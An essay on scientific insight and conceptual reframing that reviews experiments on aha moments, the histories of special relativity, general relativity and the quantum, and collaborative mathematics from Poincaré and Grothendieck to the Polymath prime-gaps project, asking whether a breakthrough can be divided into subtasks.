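There is fairly good evidence that people often become aware of a solution suddenly. Whether they also restructure the problem suddenly seems to vary with the puzzle and with how researchers measure the restructuring.

### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Most of these studies used students and small puzzles. For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025), Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues filmed six mathematicians with doctoral-level training as they worked alone at blackboards in their own departments. Each tried to prove two statements from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest so hard that the median score in most years is zero or one out of 120. In just over four hours of film, the mathematicians exclaimed something like "aha" or "oh, I see" 24 times.

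The researchers logged every shift of attention from one piece of writing on the board to another, more than 4,600 in total. They calculated how surprising each shift was, given what the mathematician had done in the previous minute. The surprisal of a shift with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, so a shift with probability 1/2 scores 1 and a shift with probability 1/4 scores 2.

One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. She usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers, a shift with a probability of 0.44 and a surprisal of 1.2. About halfway through, she looked from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board, a shift with a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of 3.16. About thirty seconds later, she had a sudden insight.

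Across all the sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 before an insight and 1.07 when no insight was near. It started to climb more than two minutes before the exclamation and dropped steeply afterwards. When the researchers shuffled the order of the shifts 500 times, the shuffled data rarely showed a rise as large. But the rise is small, equivalent to the probability of a typical shift falling from about 48% to 43%. It is an average pattern and can't reliably predict when a particular mathematician is about to have an idea.

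To show how a gradual build-up could end in a jump, the researchers wrote down a simple model. Understanding, *U*, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (complete understanding), and changes according to

d*U*/d*t* = γ*I* − *F*.

*I* is the drive towards a better idea, and it is strongest when understanding is poor. *F* is the pull back towards the original idea. This pull grows as the solver starts to move away from that idea, but fades as the solver nears the new one. γ is the weight given to the drive.

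When γ is small, the two forces balance at a low level of understanding, and the solver stays confused. As γ slowly rises, the balance becomes less stable, and small disturbances push understanding further from the balance point before it returns. Once γ passes about 0.26, the drive exceeds even the strongest pull. The confused state no longer exists, and understanding shoots up towards 1, even though γ has risen only gradually. The researchers don't claim that mathematicians' minds work like this, but the model shows that a gradual change can produce a sudden result.

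The film can't show what causes the restlessness. Scientific American noted that the mathematicians may have moved to new parts of the board because an idea was already forming, or because they were frustrated and looked for connections until they found one. Tabatabaeian and colleagues also suggest that the board itself helps, because a person can connect two pieces of writing with a glance instead of holding both in memory. The researchers studied only six people, and they counted exclamations rather than correct ideas.

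### When the feeling is wrong

Researchers have found that solutions to word puzzles, anagrams, magic tricks and other tasks are more often correct when they come with an aha experience. The feeling can also accompany learning. For *Now I Get It!* (2024), Barot, Chevalier and colleagues taught 56 people about geodesics, the straightest possible paths on a curved surface. The 34 who reported a "Eureka" moment tended to learn the idea better and to apply it to new surfaces.

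But solving a problem correctly is not the same as restructuring it. Wiley and Miller separated the two by asking 377 students for the first move they considered on each of four puzzles, two with matchstick equations and two that involved rearranging a shape. The students then had three minutes to solve each puzzle and, without being told whether they were right, rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution felt like an aha moment.

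Correct answers got higher ratings on all four puzzles, by amounts ranging from 0.4 points on one of the matchstick equations to about 1.35 on the two shape puzzles. Overall, correctness explained only about 9% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not, so a strong feeling is a rather poor guide to whether any single answer is correct.

The feeling was strongest in people whose first move was already right. If it came from restructuring, it should have been strongest in people who began with a wrong move and recovered. On the matchstick equations, people who recovered from a wrong start gave ratings no higher than people who got the answer wrong. Wiley and Miller concede that some students may have restructured the puzzle before they reported a first move. They also found that only 164 of the 382 correct solutions followed a wrong first move, so many solvers had no wrong start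 to recover from.

One proposal is that people infer their own restructuring from other signs, such as how easily an answer came and how pleased they are with it, rather than observing it directly. This would explain false insights, in which a wrong answer arrives with the full aha experience. Anything that makes an idea come to mind easily can produce the feeling, and experimenters have induced it by exposing people to related words beforehand. People can also have an aha experience without solving anything. In the study by Kizilirmak and colleagues, participants reported one for 57% of the riddles they had failed to solve, after the computer showed them the answer.

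This weakens the testimony of famous discoverers. Henri Poincaré wrote that a mathematical idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it. But he was reporting only what he had noticed. The mathematicians at the blackboard might have given a similar account, even though their behaviour had begun to change minutes earlier.

### From puzzles to discoveries

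Everyone in these studies worked alone, so the studies can't show that a group would have failed. The feeling that a solution arrived whole doesn't show it either. With III = III + III, one helper who sees only the plus sign could list what its two sticks can form, including an equals sign, and another could check whether III = III = III is true. A simple program could try every possible move of every stick. It would have no trouble with the plus sign, because it has no habits from school arithmetic to overcome. Much of the difficulty in these puzzles comes from human experience, and an AI would share it only to the extent that it had learned the same habits.

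The puzzles also take only minutes, the solver already has all the necessary knowledge, and the experimenter knows the answer. A scientist may spend years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution, and may need a concept that nobody has yet. Constraints and misleading signs of progress could well hold scientists back too, but these experiments can't show how much of a scientific discovery consists of overcoming them.

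One result does give premise 3 some support. When people had failed to correct VI = VI + VI after five minutes, Graf and colleagues told them that they could change the operators too. The hint identified the assumption that was holding them back, and they looked at the operators at once. But only about one in six then solved the equation, and those who did shifted their attention to the plus sign gradually. Most people still couldn't work out what to replace the assumption with after learning it was wrong.

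## Reframing in physics: relativity and the quantum

People who doubt that a reframing can be divided up often have Albert Einstein in mind, and his two theories of relativity are good test cases, along with the origin of quantum theory. Each case raises the same four questions: what was reframed, how long it took, which parts other people supplied, and what one person had to keep in mind at once. The last question matters most for premise 3, that a reframing cannot be assembled from subtasks.

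### Special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists pictured light as a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all of space. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so an ether wind should have blown through every laboratory and affected the light there. Experimenters looked for this effect many times and found nothing.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz tried to explain why. Calculations about moving bodies were very hard, because a moving charge is a current, the current makes a magnetic field, and the field acts back on the charge. In the 1890s Lorentz found a rule that turned the solution of an easy problem, about bodies at rest in the ether, into the solution of a hard one, about bodies moving through it. The rule replaced ordinary time, *t*, with a "local time" that depended on position. In its full form, local time is

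*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the speed of the moving bodies, *x* is the position along their direction of motion and *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's speed the square root is almost exactly 1, so the important term is *vx*/*c*². For two places 300,000 kilometres apart along the direction of motion, it comes to a ten-thousandth of a second. Lorentz did not think this was what clocks showed. He used local time as an aid to calculation and took *t* to be the real time.

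Darrigol (2005), in *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*, describes how Henri Poincaré found a physical meaning for local time in 1900. Suppose two people travel through the ether at speed *v*, one a distance *L* ahead of the other. They don't know that they are moving, so they set their clocks by exchanging light signals and assuming that the signal takes the same time each way. It actually takes *L*/(*c* − *v*) to reach the person in front and *L*/(*c* + *v*) to come back. Half the difference is very nearly *vL*/*c*², so their clocks differ by Lorentz's correction. By June 1905 Poincaré also had the exact equations. But he still believed that clocks at rest in the ether showed the true time and moving clocks only an apparent time, even though no experiment could reveal which clocks were moving.

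Einstein finished his own paper that same month, and it had no true time in it. His argument uses a clock at each end of a moving platform. Both clocks flash, and the flashes reach a woman in the middle together, so she judges that the clocks flashed at the same time. A man on the ground sees her moving away from the rear flash and towards the front one. If light has the same speed for him as for her, he must conclude that the rear clock flashed first. Poincaré would have said that at most one of them is right about the true time. For Einstein, each is right in their own frame of reference, and there is no further fact about which flash came first. In 1907 he wrote that one needed only to realise that Lorentz's local time "can simply be defined as 'time'".

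Einstein changed the representation without changing the predictions. Darrigol points out that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories agree about every experiment on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, so physicists could have kept the ether and still got the right numbers. Einstein's theory gave them an explanation. Lorentz had to assume that the unknown forces holding an electron together change with motion exactly as electrical forces do, whereas in Einstein's theory all forces must change alike because they act in the same space and time. Poincaré had noticed that such a reason was missing, and complained of formulas that agreed only by "some happy coincidence".

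Nearly everything else in Einstein's paper already existed somewhere, as Darrigol's inventory shows:

| Part of the 1905 paper | Who already had it |
|---|---|
| The principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion | Poincaré, Alfred Bucherer |
| The transformation equations | Lorentz and Joseph Larmor (most of them), Poincaré (all) |
| Rejection of the ether | Emil Cohn, Bucherer |
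| A physical meaning for local time | Poincaré, Cohn, Max Abraham |
| The slowing of moving clocks | Larmor and Cohn (hints) |
| The equations of motion for a fast electron | Lorentz, Poincaré |

Unlike any of these people, Einstein reformed the concepts of space and time and derived the equations from two general principles. In a 1955 letter quoted by the editors of the Einstein Papers, he said that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's 1895 book but not Lorentz's later work or Poincaré's paper building on it. The 1895 book contains only the approximate rule *t* − *vx*/*c*², and Einstein derived the full formula himself.

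Whether special relativity was one person's discovery depends partly on what counts as the theory. In a 2024 book, Jean-Marc Ginoux argued that Poincaré had its essential mathematics first. Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, replies that Poincaré considered the procedure for setting clocks a convenient fiction, while Einstein took the same procedure as the definition of time. Several people produced the equations between them, so Einstein made the breakthrough alone only if it is narrowed to the new meaning of time, the one step that nobody else took.

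### The years before 1905

In *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, the historian of science John Norton describes most of a decade of work before that step. According to Norton, the decisive moment came when Einstein thought about a magnet and a loop of wire. Moving the magnet past the wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, yet the accepted theory explained the two cases differently, with an electric field driving the current in one and no electric field in the other. Einstein found this unbearable. He concluded that whether there is an electric field depends on how the observer is moving, and that uniform motion through the ether should have no place in the theory.

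Einstein could not make this work with the ordinary ideas of space and time. For a while he tried a theory in which light moves at *c* relative to whatever emits it, like a ball thrown from a train. It failed for several reasons. The main one, in Norton's reconstruction, was that a light wave would have to carry some trace of how fast its source was moving, and the only properties of a wave that physicists knew of were its intensity, colour and polarisation. Einstein later recalled that he gradually despaired of working out the true laws from known facts and started to look for a general principle instead.

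Einstein's final step to special relativity was quick. In a lecture at Kyoto in 1922, published in English as *How I created the theory of relativity* (1982), he said that he had spent almost a year failing to reconcile Lorentz's theory with the constant speed of light. Then he took the problem to his friend Michele Besso in Bern. They discussed every aspect of it, and Einstein suddenly saw the answer. The next day he thanked Besso and told him that he had solved the problem completely. The paper took about five more weeks. But in a letter quoted in the notes to the Einstein Papers' *Kyoto Lecture*, Einstein denied that the idea was born in those weeks and wrote that the "arguments and building blocks" had been years in preparation.

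In *Discovering the Relativity of Simultaneity*, Norton finds no direct evidence that Einstein made the discovery by thinking about clocks and light signals, though people often assume so because Einstein's paper presents it that way. Norton conjectures another route. Astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly because the Earth moves while starlight travels down the tube. Lorentz had used local time to show that the tilt would be the same if the star were moving and the Earth were at rest. He regarded these as two different situations, but someone already convinced that only relative motion matters would see one situation described in two ways, and would then have to accept local time as a perfectly good time. If Norton is right, Einstein used the famous analysis of clocks to explain a discovery he had already made.

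Norton's account gives premise 3 some support. He argues that nobody before Einstein had reason to think about what "simultaneous" means, because analysing clocks and light signals leads to ordinary Newtonian results unless one also knows how strangely light behaves. If Einstein had asked a philosopher to analyse simultaneity without mentioning electrodynamics, the philosopher would probably have written a sensible essay of no use to physics. The idea was valuable only to someone who also had in mind the magnet and the wire, the success of Lorentz's equations and the failure of the alternative theory of light.

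But Poincaré had most of this in mind too. He knew the electrodynamics better than almost anyone, had stated the relativity principle, and had written that people have no direct intuition of whether distant events are simultaneous. So having the whole problem in mind may have been necessary for reframing it, but it can't have been enough.

### General relativity

Special relativity applied only to observers in uniform motion and did not cover gravity. In 1907 Einstein was sitting in the patent office in Bern when he realized that a man in free fall would not feel his own weight. Conversely, a man in a rocket accelerating through empty space could feel as heavy as he does on Earth. Physicists had treated gravity as a force and acceleration as a kind of motion. Einstein proposed that, over a small region, no experiment can distinguish the effects of gravity from those of acceleration.

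Einstein needed eight more years to turn this into a theory. By 1912 he had realised that ordinary geometry fails for accelerated observers, and that he might need something like Carl Friedrich Gauss's theory of curved surfaces. Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, recounts how Einstein asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics, whether a suitable geometry existed. Grossmann told him the next day to use Bernhard Riemann's, which works in any number of dimensions.

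That exchange is close to a real subtask, because a mathematician could have answered Einstein's question without knowing what it had to do with gravity, though Grossmann did know and went on to work on the theory himself. The answer saved Einstein a lot of searching, but most of the reframing was in the question, since he had already decided that gravity might be a matter of geometry.

In Riemann's geometry, distances between neighbouring points depend on a set of numbers called the metric. The metric has ten numbers at each point of space and time, and Einstein now took them to describe gravity as well. He still had to find the field equations, which specify how matter determines the ten numbers. The equations had to conserve energy and momentum, and to reduce to Isaac Newton's law of gravity where gravity is weak. Einstein also wanted them to keep the same form in any system of coordinates,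 a property called general covariance.

Einstein kept a notebook during the winter of 1912–13, so historians can follow this part of his work without relying on his memory. In it he wrote down an equation, added a term to satisfy one condition, found that the result broke another, and tried again. Some of the equations he rejected were nearly right. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, says that Einstein came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory but missed it and lost about three years.

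One obstacle was that Einstein expected a weak, unchanging gravitational field to leave space flat and affect only one of the ten numbers, the one connected with time. In the correct theory, space curves too. His mistake made the promising equations seem to contradict Newton, and in 1913 he and Grossmann published a different set that lacked general covariance. Historians call this theory the *Entwurf*, German for "outline".

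Astronomers already had an observation that could test the *Entwurf* theory. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and about 45 ± 5 seconds of arc per century of this shift remained unexplained. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and Besso calculated the shift that the theory predicted. Of the 51 manuscript pages that Besso's family kept, 24 are in Einstein's handwriting, 24 are in Besso's, and three have substantial contributions from both. Einstein worked out the Sun's gravitational field, Besso derived the equation for a planet moving in it, and Einstein solved that equation. He got 1,821 seconds, which was far too large, and wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the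 result was 100 times too large. Besso seems to have been the first to find the mistake.

The corrected figure was 18 seconds, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about it and worked on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, since a prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory, while 18 was only disappointing.

By the autumn of 1915 he had other reasons to give up the *Entwurf*. It could not handle rotation as he had hoped, and his proof that its equations were the only possible ones was faulty. *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) quotes him admitting that he had "completely lost trust" in the equations and was returning to general covariance, which he had abandoned "with a heavy heart". He was also in a hurry, because David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, had heard him lecture on the problem that summer and was now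 working on it too. Einstein presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in four weeks. In the third, on 18 November, he derived 43 seconds for Mercury. Hilbert congratulated him on how fast he could calculate, unaware that Einstein had done much of the work with Besso two years earlier. Einstein presented the final equations on 25 November.

### Which parts were reframing

Two steps in this history fit the definition of conceptual reframing well. In 1907 Einstein identified gravity with acceleration, and in 1912 he began to treat gravity as geometry. Both changed the elements of the problem, and the notebook calculations would have made no sense without them. The notebook mostly records a search. Einstein knew what a solution had to look like and tried one candidate after another. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot make Einstein's original leap, but also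 describes the work of 1913 to 1915 as a search that a modern AI could plausibly carry out.

The line between reframing and search is less clear than this suggests. Suppose Einstein had asked an assistant in 1913 to check whether the notebook equations gave Newton's law for a weak field that affects only one of the ten numbers. A perfect assistant would have said no. The question wrongly assumed that a weak field affects only one of the numbers, and nobody who saw only the question could have known that. Einstein had to give up this assumption, much as people solving matchstick equations have to give up the assumption that the plus sign is fixed.

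Einstein also had to decide which requirement to abandon when they seemed to conflict. Checking any one of them is fairly self-contained, but choosing between them required a sense of how secure each one was and how much of the theory depended on it. This judgment is probably the best candidate for what one person had to hold in mind together. Einstein did hold it all in mind, but he still chose wrongly in 1913, when he gave up general covariance and kept his belief about weak fields.

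How much Einstein's friends contributed is disputed, partly because he described their help ungenerously. He once wrote that Grossmann had guided him through the mathematical literature but contributed "nothing of substance to the results", and he did not thank Besso in the Mercury paper. Weinstein concludes that both made substantial contributions, but that the basic framework remained mostly Einstein's.

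### The quantum

A hole in the side of a hot oven glows with a mixture of colours that depends on the oven's temperature, not its material. In October 1900 the Berlin physicist Max Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements of this glow. To explain why the formula worked, he imagined the oven walls as full of tiny electrical oscillators, which he called resonators, and used Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the ways a fixed amount of energy can be spread among them.

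To count the ways, Planck cut the energy into equal pieces. If *N* resonators share *P* pieces, the number of ways is

(*N* + *P* − 1)! / (*P*! (*N* − 1)!).

With two resonators and three pieces it is four: three and none, two and one, one and two, or none and three. Boltzmann had used such pieces for gases as a convenience, and could make them as small as he liked at the end. Planck could not. To get his formula, each piece had to have the energy *h*ν, where ν is the frequency of the resonators and *h* is a new constant of nature. The average energy of a resonator at temperature *T* then comes out as

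*U* = *h*ν / (*e*^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1),

where *k* is the constant that relates temperature to energy.

Textbooks usually say Planck discovered that a resonator can only have an energy of 0, *h*ν, 2*h*ν and so on. Thomas Kuhn denied this in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978). On his reading, the pieces of size *h*ν were only the widths of the bins into which Planck sorted resonators for counting. A resonator could have any energy within its bin, and it gained and lost energy smoothly, as existing physics required. Planck relied on that physics elsewhere in the same derivation. He also wrote that if the total energy did not divide into a whole number of pieces, one should take a nearby whole number, which suggests he did not consider the division a law of nature.

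Einstein and the Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest saw the break with existing physics. In 1905 Einstein showed that, on the accepted theory, every resonator should have the same average energy, *kT*, whatever its frequency. Since there is no highest frequency, the oven would have to contain infinite energy. So Planck's formula could not follow from the physics he thought he was using. Einstein also found that high-frequency light behaves in one respect like a gas. The chance of finding all *n* molecules of a gas in half of its container is (1/2)^*n*. The chance of finding all of the light, with total energy *E*, in half of its container is (1/2)^(*E*/*h*ν), as if the light consisted of *E*/*h*ν separate particles. In 1906 he argued that Planck's derivation works only if the energy of a resonator comes in whole multiples of *h*ν. Ehrenfest reached a similar conclusion in his own analysis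 of Planck's theory. Kuhn thought Planck himself did not accept this discontinuity until about 1908.

If Kuhn is right, no single person made this reframing. Berlin experimenters supplied the measurements, Boltzmann the counting method and Planck the formula, and Einstein and Ehrenfest worked out what the formula meant. The change took about six years, or eight if we count until Planck accepted it. Einstein did not have to repeat Planck's long struggle with the theory of heat, because Planck's result fitted on one line and he could start from it. But nobody had assigned Einstein a subtask, and he understood the problem at least as well as Planck did.

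Historians have objected to Kuhn's account since it appeared. Martin Klein, who had written the best-known earlier history, complained that Kuhn read Planck's 1900 papers in light of his 1906 lectures, which presented the argument differently. In December 1900 Planck had called the division of energy into a definite number of equal parts "the most essential point of the whole calculation". Clayton Gearhart, who reviewed the dispute in 2002, thought that Planck had been noncommittal. Planck's method let him avoid saying what a single resonator does.

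The disagreement matters less for premise 3 than for Planck's reputation. Klein also believed that Planck did not see in 1900 how deep the break was. Either Planck wrote down a new representation without recognising it, or he wrote down a formula for which other people found the representation. In both cases, people other than Planck understood what his formula meant.

### How far the cases go

The records behind these stories vary widely in quality. For general relativity, historians have a notebook, calculations, published papers and letters from the years in question. For special relativity, Norton points to an almost complete lack of documents from before 1905. The story about Besso comes from a talk that Einstein gave in German, without notes, 17 years later. The only record is the Japanese notes of his interpreter, Jun Ishiwara. In the Einstein Papers' *Einstein's Lecture at Kyoto University*,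 the editors ask readers to treat it with caution. Planck's best-known description of his discovery, as an "act of desperation", comes from a 1931 letter.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember discoveries that have a hero, and they tend to supply one where there wasn't one, as in the usual story that credits Planck alone with the quantum. A fair test of premise 2, that breakthroughs come from reframing, would include important discoveries that nobody tells stories about and the many physicists who spent years on a whole problem and reframed nothing. Even the heroes may not have been necessary. Einstein thought in 1955 that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery" in 1905, and cases of several people independently making the same discovery give some reason to believe him.

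The two relativity cases support a modest version of the one-mind view. Einstein worked on each problem for seven or eight years, took most of the ideas he used from others, and made the central change himself. Other people's contributions were easiest to separate from his own once he had chosen the framework, when he could ask Grossmann for a geometry or share a calculation with Besso. The cases give much less support to the idea of a single leap, because what looks like a leap in the retelling came after years of failed attempts.

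The histories of relativity and the quantum can't show that no division of the work would have succeeded, because nobody tried one. No institute in 1900 split the electrodynamics of moving bodies into a thousand questions, gave them to people who couldn't see the whole problem, and then combined the answers. The physicists in Darrigol's table had most of the pieces between them, but they were rivals and correspondents pursuing their own theories, and nobody had the job of combining the pieces.

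## Reframing in mathematics: new definitions and shared programmes

Unlike the physicists of 1900, mathematicians have sometimes deliberately divided a major problem among themselves. They have also left first-hand accounts of reframing, the most famous being Henri Poincaré's story of the omnibus.

Around 1880 Poincaré was a young lecturer at Caen, looking for functions that repeat in an unusual way. The sine function repeats whenever its input grows by 2π. Elliptic functions repeat in two directions, so they divide the plane into equal parallelograms and take the same values in each. Poincaré wanted functions that repeat when their input *z* changes to

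(*az* + *b*) / (*cz* + *d*), with *ad* − *bc* = 1.

Changes like this divide half of the plane into tiles with curved sides. He named the functions Fuchsian, after the mathematician Lazarus Fuchs.

By his own account, Poincaré spent fifteen days trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had established that one class of them existed. He then deliberately used the analogy with elliptic functions to work out how to write them down. Later, on a geological excursion, he was stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances when it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, went on with a conversation, and checked the idea when he got home.

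In the simplest case, a function has the same value at *z* and 2*z*. Its tiles are half-rings, one between distances 1 and 2 from the origin, the next between 2 and 4, and the next between 4 and 8. Each looks twice as wide as the one before. But in Nikolai Lobachevsky's non-Euclidean geometry, as Eugenio Beltrami had pictured it on a half-plane, a vertical line from height *p* to height *q* has length ln(*q*/*p*). The lines from 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 therefore all have length ln 2, and the half-rings are all the same size. Poincaré's awkward substitutions had become rigid motions, like sliding a tile across a floor, so he could use geometry to reason about them.

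He told this story in 1908, nearly thirty years later, and left out how he came to the tiling problem. According to *L'œuvre de Henri Poincaré*, a French survey of his mathematics, he seems to have reached it through non-Euclidean geometry, which he was studying at the time. If so, he had already connected the two subjects before he reached the omnibus, and there he noticed that they matched exactly. Poincaré believed that such moments came only after days of apparently fruitless effort, and that they supplied the starting point for a calculation but never the finished result. He also admitted that the feeling of certainty was sometimes mistaken, especially about ideas that came to him in bed.

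A geometer who knew Beltrami's work could probably have recognised Poincaré's formula from a short note, but someone first had to think of asking, as Einstein did with Grossmann.

### Definitions that make a theorem easy

Poincaré found his new description in another subject, but mathematicians often have to build their own, by looking for definitions that make a hard theorem easy. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi sorted equations into six kinds, such as "squares and roots equal numbers", and gave a separate rule for each, because he did not use negative numbers. With zero and negative numbers, one formula is enough for every quadratic equation. Finding the formula took no more ingenuity than finding al-Khwarizmi's rules, and most of the work went into deciding what should count as a number.

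In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes doing this kind of work himself. He considers his second-best result to be Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint in Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. The proof takes a few pages, and the preliminaries are in principle even easier, since they repeat a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. He knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it, and stating it was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" ought to exist and finding the definitions to express it.

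One of those definitions later helped Bessis prove a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his reputation. He thinks mathematicians gave him credit for the wrong achievement. This story is convenient for him, because his essay argues that mathematicians undervalue definitions. But it is better evidence than most recollections of discovery, because any specialist can check in the preprint how short the proof is. If he is right about how mathematicians award credit, a list of famous theorems will leave out many of the people who did the reframing.

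Bessis never wrote out the hundreds of pages of preliminaries. Much of that material is now in a 700-page book on Garside theory. Once the definitions existed, other people could work through their consequences.

### Grothendieck and the Weil conjectures

Alexander Grothendieck wrote definitions on a far larger scale. His best-known target was a set of conjectures André Weil published in 1949 about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems.

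In one number system, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. The equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has eight solutions in this system, and mathematicians add one more "at infinity", which makes nine. They can enlarge the system to 25 numbers by adding a square root of 2, much as they enlarge the real numbers by adding a square root of −1. The larger system has 27 solutions, including the one at infinity. Further enlargements have 125 numbers, 625, and so on.

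The first count determines all the others. It differs from 5 + 1 by 3, so find the two complex numbers α and β whose sum is −3 and whose product is 5. The number of solutions in the system with 5^*s* numbers is then

*N*ₛ = 5^*s* + 1 − α^*s* − β^*s*.

For *s* = 2, α² + β² is (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, which gives a count of 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. Both α and β have size √5, so the count is always close to 5^*s* + 1. Weil had proved rules like these for curves, and he conjectured that similar ones hold for equations in any number of variables.

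The formulas looked like those topologists use to relate the number of points that a transformation leaves fixed to the holes in a shape. McLarty (2003) notes in *The Rising Sea* that Weil sketched a proof strategy based on topology. But topology deals with continuous shapes, and these solutions are scattered points, so someone had to work out what a "hole" could mean for them.

Jean-Pierre Serre took up the project around 1953 and soon recruited Grothendieck. *McLarty on Grothendieck's Buffalo Lectures* records that Grothendieck had the idea for the new theory, étale cohomology, during a talk by Serre on 21 April 1958. Grothendieck and his coworkers developed this and related ideas over thousands of pages. He compared the usual way of proving a theorem to opening a nut with a hammer and chisel. He preferred to soak the nut until the shell came away by itself, which meant generalising until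 the theorem was no longer hard.

It worked for most of the problem. *The Weil Conjectures*, a short history, divides Weil's claims into four. Grothendieck and his collaborators proved three of them in 1965, though Bernard Dwork had proved the first in 1960 by quite different methods. That left the hardest, about the sizes of numbers like α and β. Grothendieck planned to derive it from further general conjectures, which nobody could prove. In 1974 his former student Pierre Deligne proved it another way, using étale cohomology for most of the argument and then adapting an estimate that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 on a different problem. The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014) compares this last step to a chisel and says Grothendieck never forgave it.

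Grothendieck comes closest here to the single mind implied by premise 3, which holds that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks. But Weil supplied the strategy, and Serre supplied much of the early machinery. Grothendieck also misjudged what the last step would take, and someone else who understood the framework saw that a cruder method would work.

### Dividing the finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups had no single central figure like Grothendieck. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 60 rotations that leave a dodecahedron looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred people proved it, in several hundred papers totalling more than 10,000 pages.

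In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from a small part of it. This part consists of the elements that commute with a chosen element that undoes itself when repeated, like a half-turn. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from the most elementary kind, has such an element. Mathematicians could then treat each possible small part as a separate case. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme to cover all the cases, and specialists took on different ones.

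These pieces of work were very large by the standards of factored cognition, the proposal to solve problems through many small contributions. A single case could occupy an expert for years. Dividing the work also hid a gap in the proof that hardly anyone was in a position to notice. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the mathematician working on one case, "quasithin" groups, had never finished his manuscript. Mathematicians cited the theorem without a complete proof for about twenty years, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. Much later, AI agents produced a computer-checked version of the whole classification.

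### The gaps between primes

A better-documented case of shared work began in May 2013, when Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed bound before. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2.

Zhang's proof uses sets of numbers such as 0, 2 and 6. Adding a whole number *n* to each gives *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6, and the question is how many of these are prime. A set is called admissible if there is no prime that divides at least one of the resulting numbers for every *n*. The set 0, 2, 4 is not admissible, because 3 always divides one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4. Zhang proved that for any admissible set of 3,500,000 numbers, infinitely many values of *n* give at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart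 than the largest and smallest numbers in the set, and he had a set in which these differ by less than 70 million.

To show that two primes must appear, he used a sieve, which gives each *n* a non-negative weight. For every *n* between *x* and 2*x*, the method takes the number of primes among the shifted numbers, subtracts 1, and multiplies by the weight. If the sum of the results is positive, at least one *n* gives two or more primes. The difficulty is choosing weights for which one can prove that the sum is positive.

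Other mathematicians started improving the number almost at once and soon organised a Polymath project, a format Timothy Gowers had devised for solving problems through many small public contributions. Several participants describe the work in Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*.

| Bound on the gap | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang | First proof of any bound |
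| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko | One crude estimate replaced |
| 59,874,594 | Tim Trudgian | Another small adjustment |
| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison | A narrower set, with some help from a computer |
| 58,885,998 | Terence Tao | A quick calculation with a different set |
| 48,112,378 | Polymath | 2,947,442 numbers in the set are enough |
| About 390,000 | Polymath | A better sieve; 34,429 numbers are enough |
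| About 280,000 | Polymath, using János Pintz's work | 26,024 numbers are enough |
| 4,680 | Polymath | Stronger estimates of how primes are spread out; 632 numbers are enough |
| 600 | James Maynard | A new kind of sieve |
| 246 | Polymath, with Maynard | Maynard's sieve, optimised; 50 numbers are enough |

Tao, who led the project, compares its five groups to a factory production line. Two groups worked on estimates of how evenly primes are distributed. A third combined their estimates, a fourth fed the result into the sieve to find how many numbers an admissible set needed, and a fifth searched for the narrowest set of that size. A programmer can do the fifth group's work without understanding Zhang's proof. Andrew Sutherland joined that group although Zhang's techniques were well outside his expertise, and Wouter Castryck, another member, admits that he did not grasp every detail of the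 rest. The first draft of the results came to 163 pages, and nobody had to absorb all of it during the research.

But some people did understand the whole. Sutherland lists a leader "who could see the whole picture" among the reasons for the project's success. Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked the entire draft line by line, doubts that such a paper would be reliable without someone firmly directing the work. Several other Polymath projects stalled, but this problem was unusually well suited to collaboration because it split naturally into parts and everyone could measure progress by a single number.

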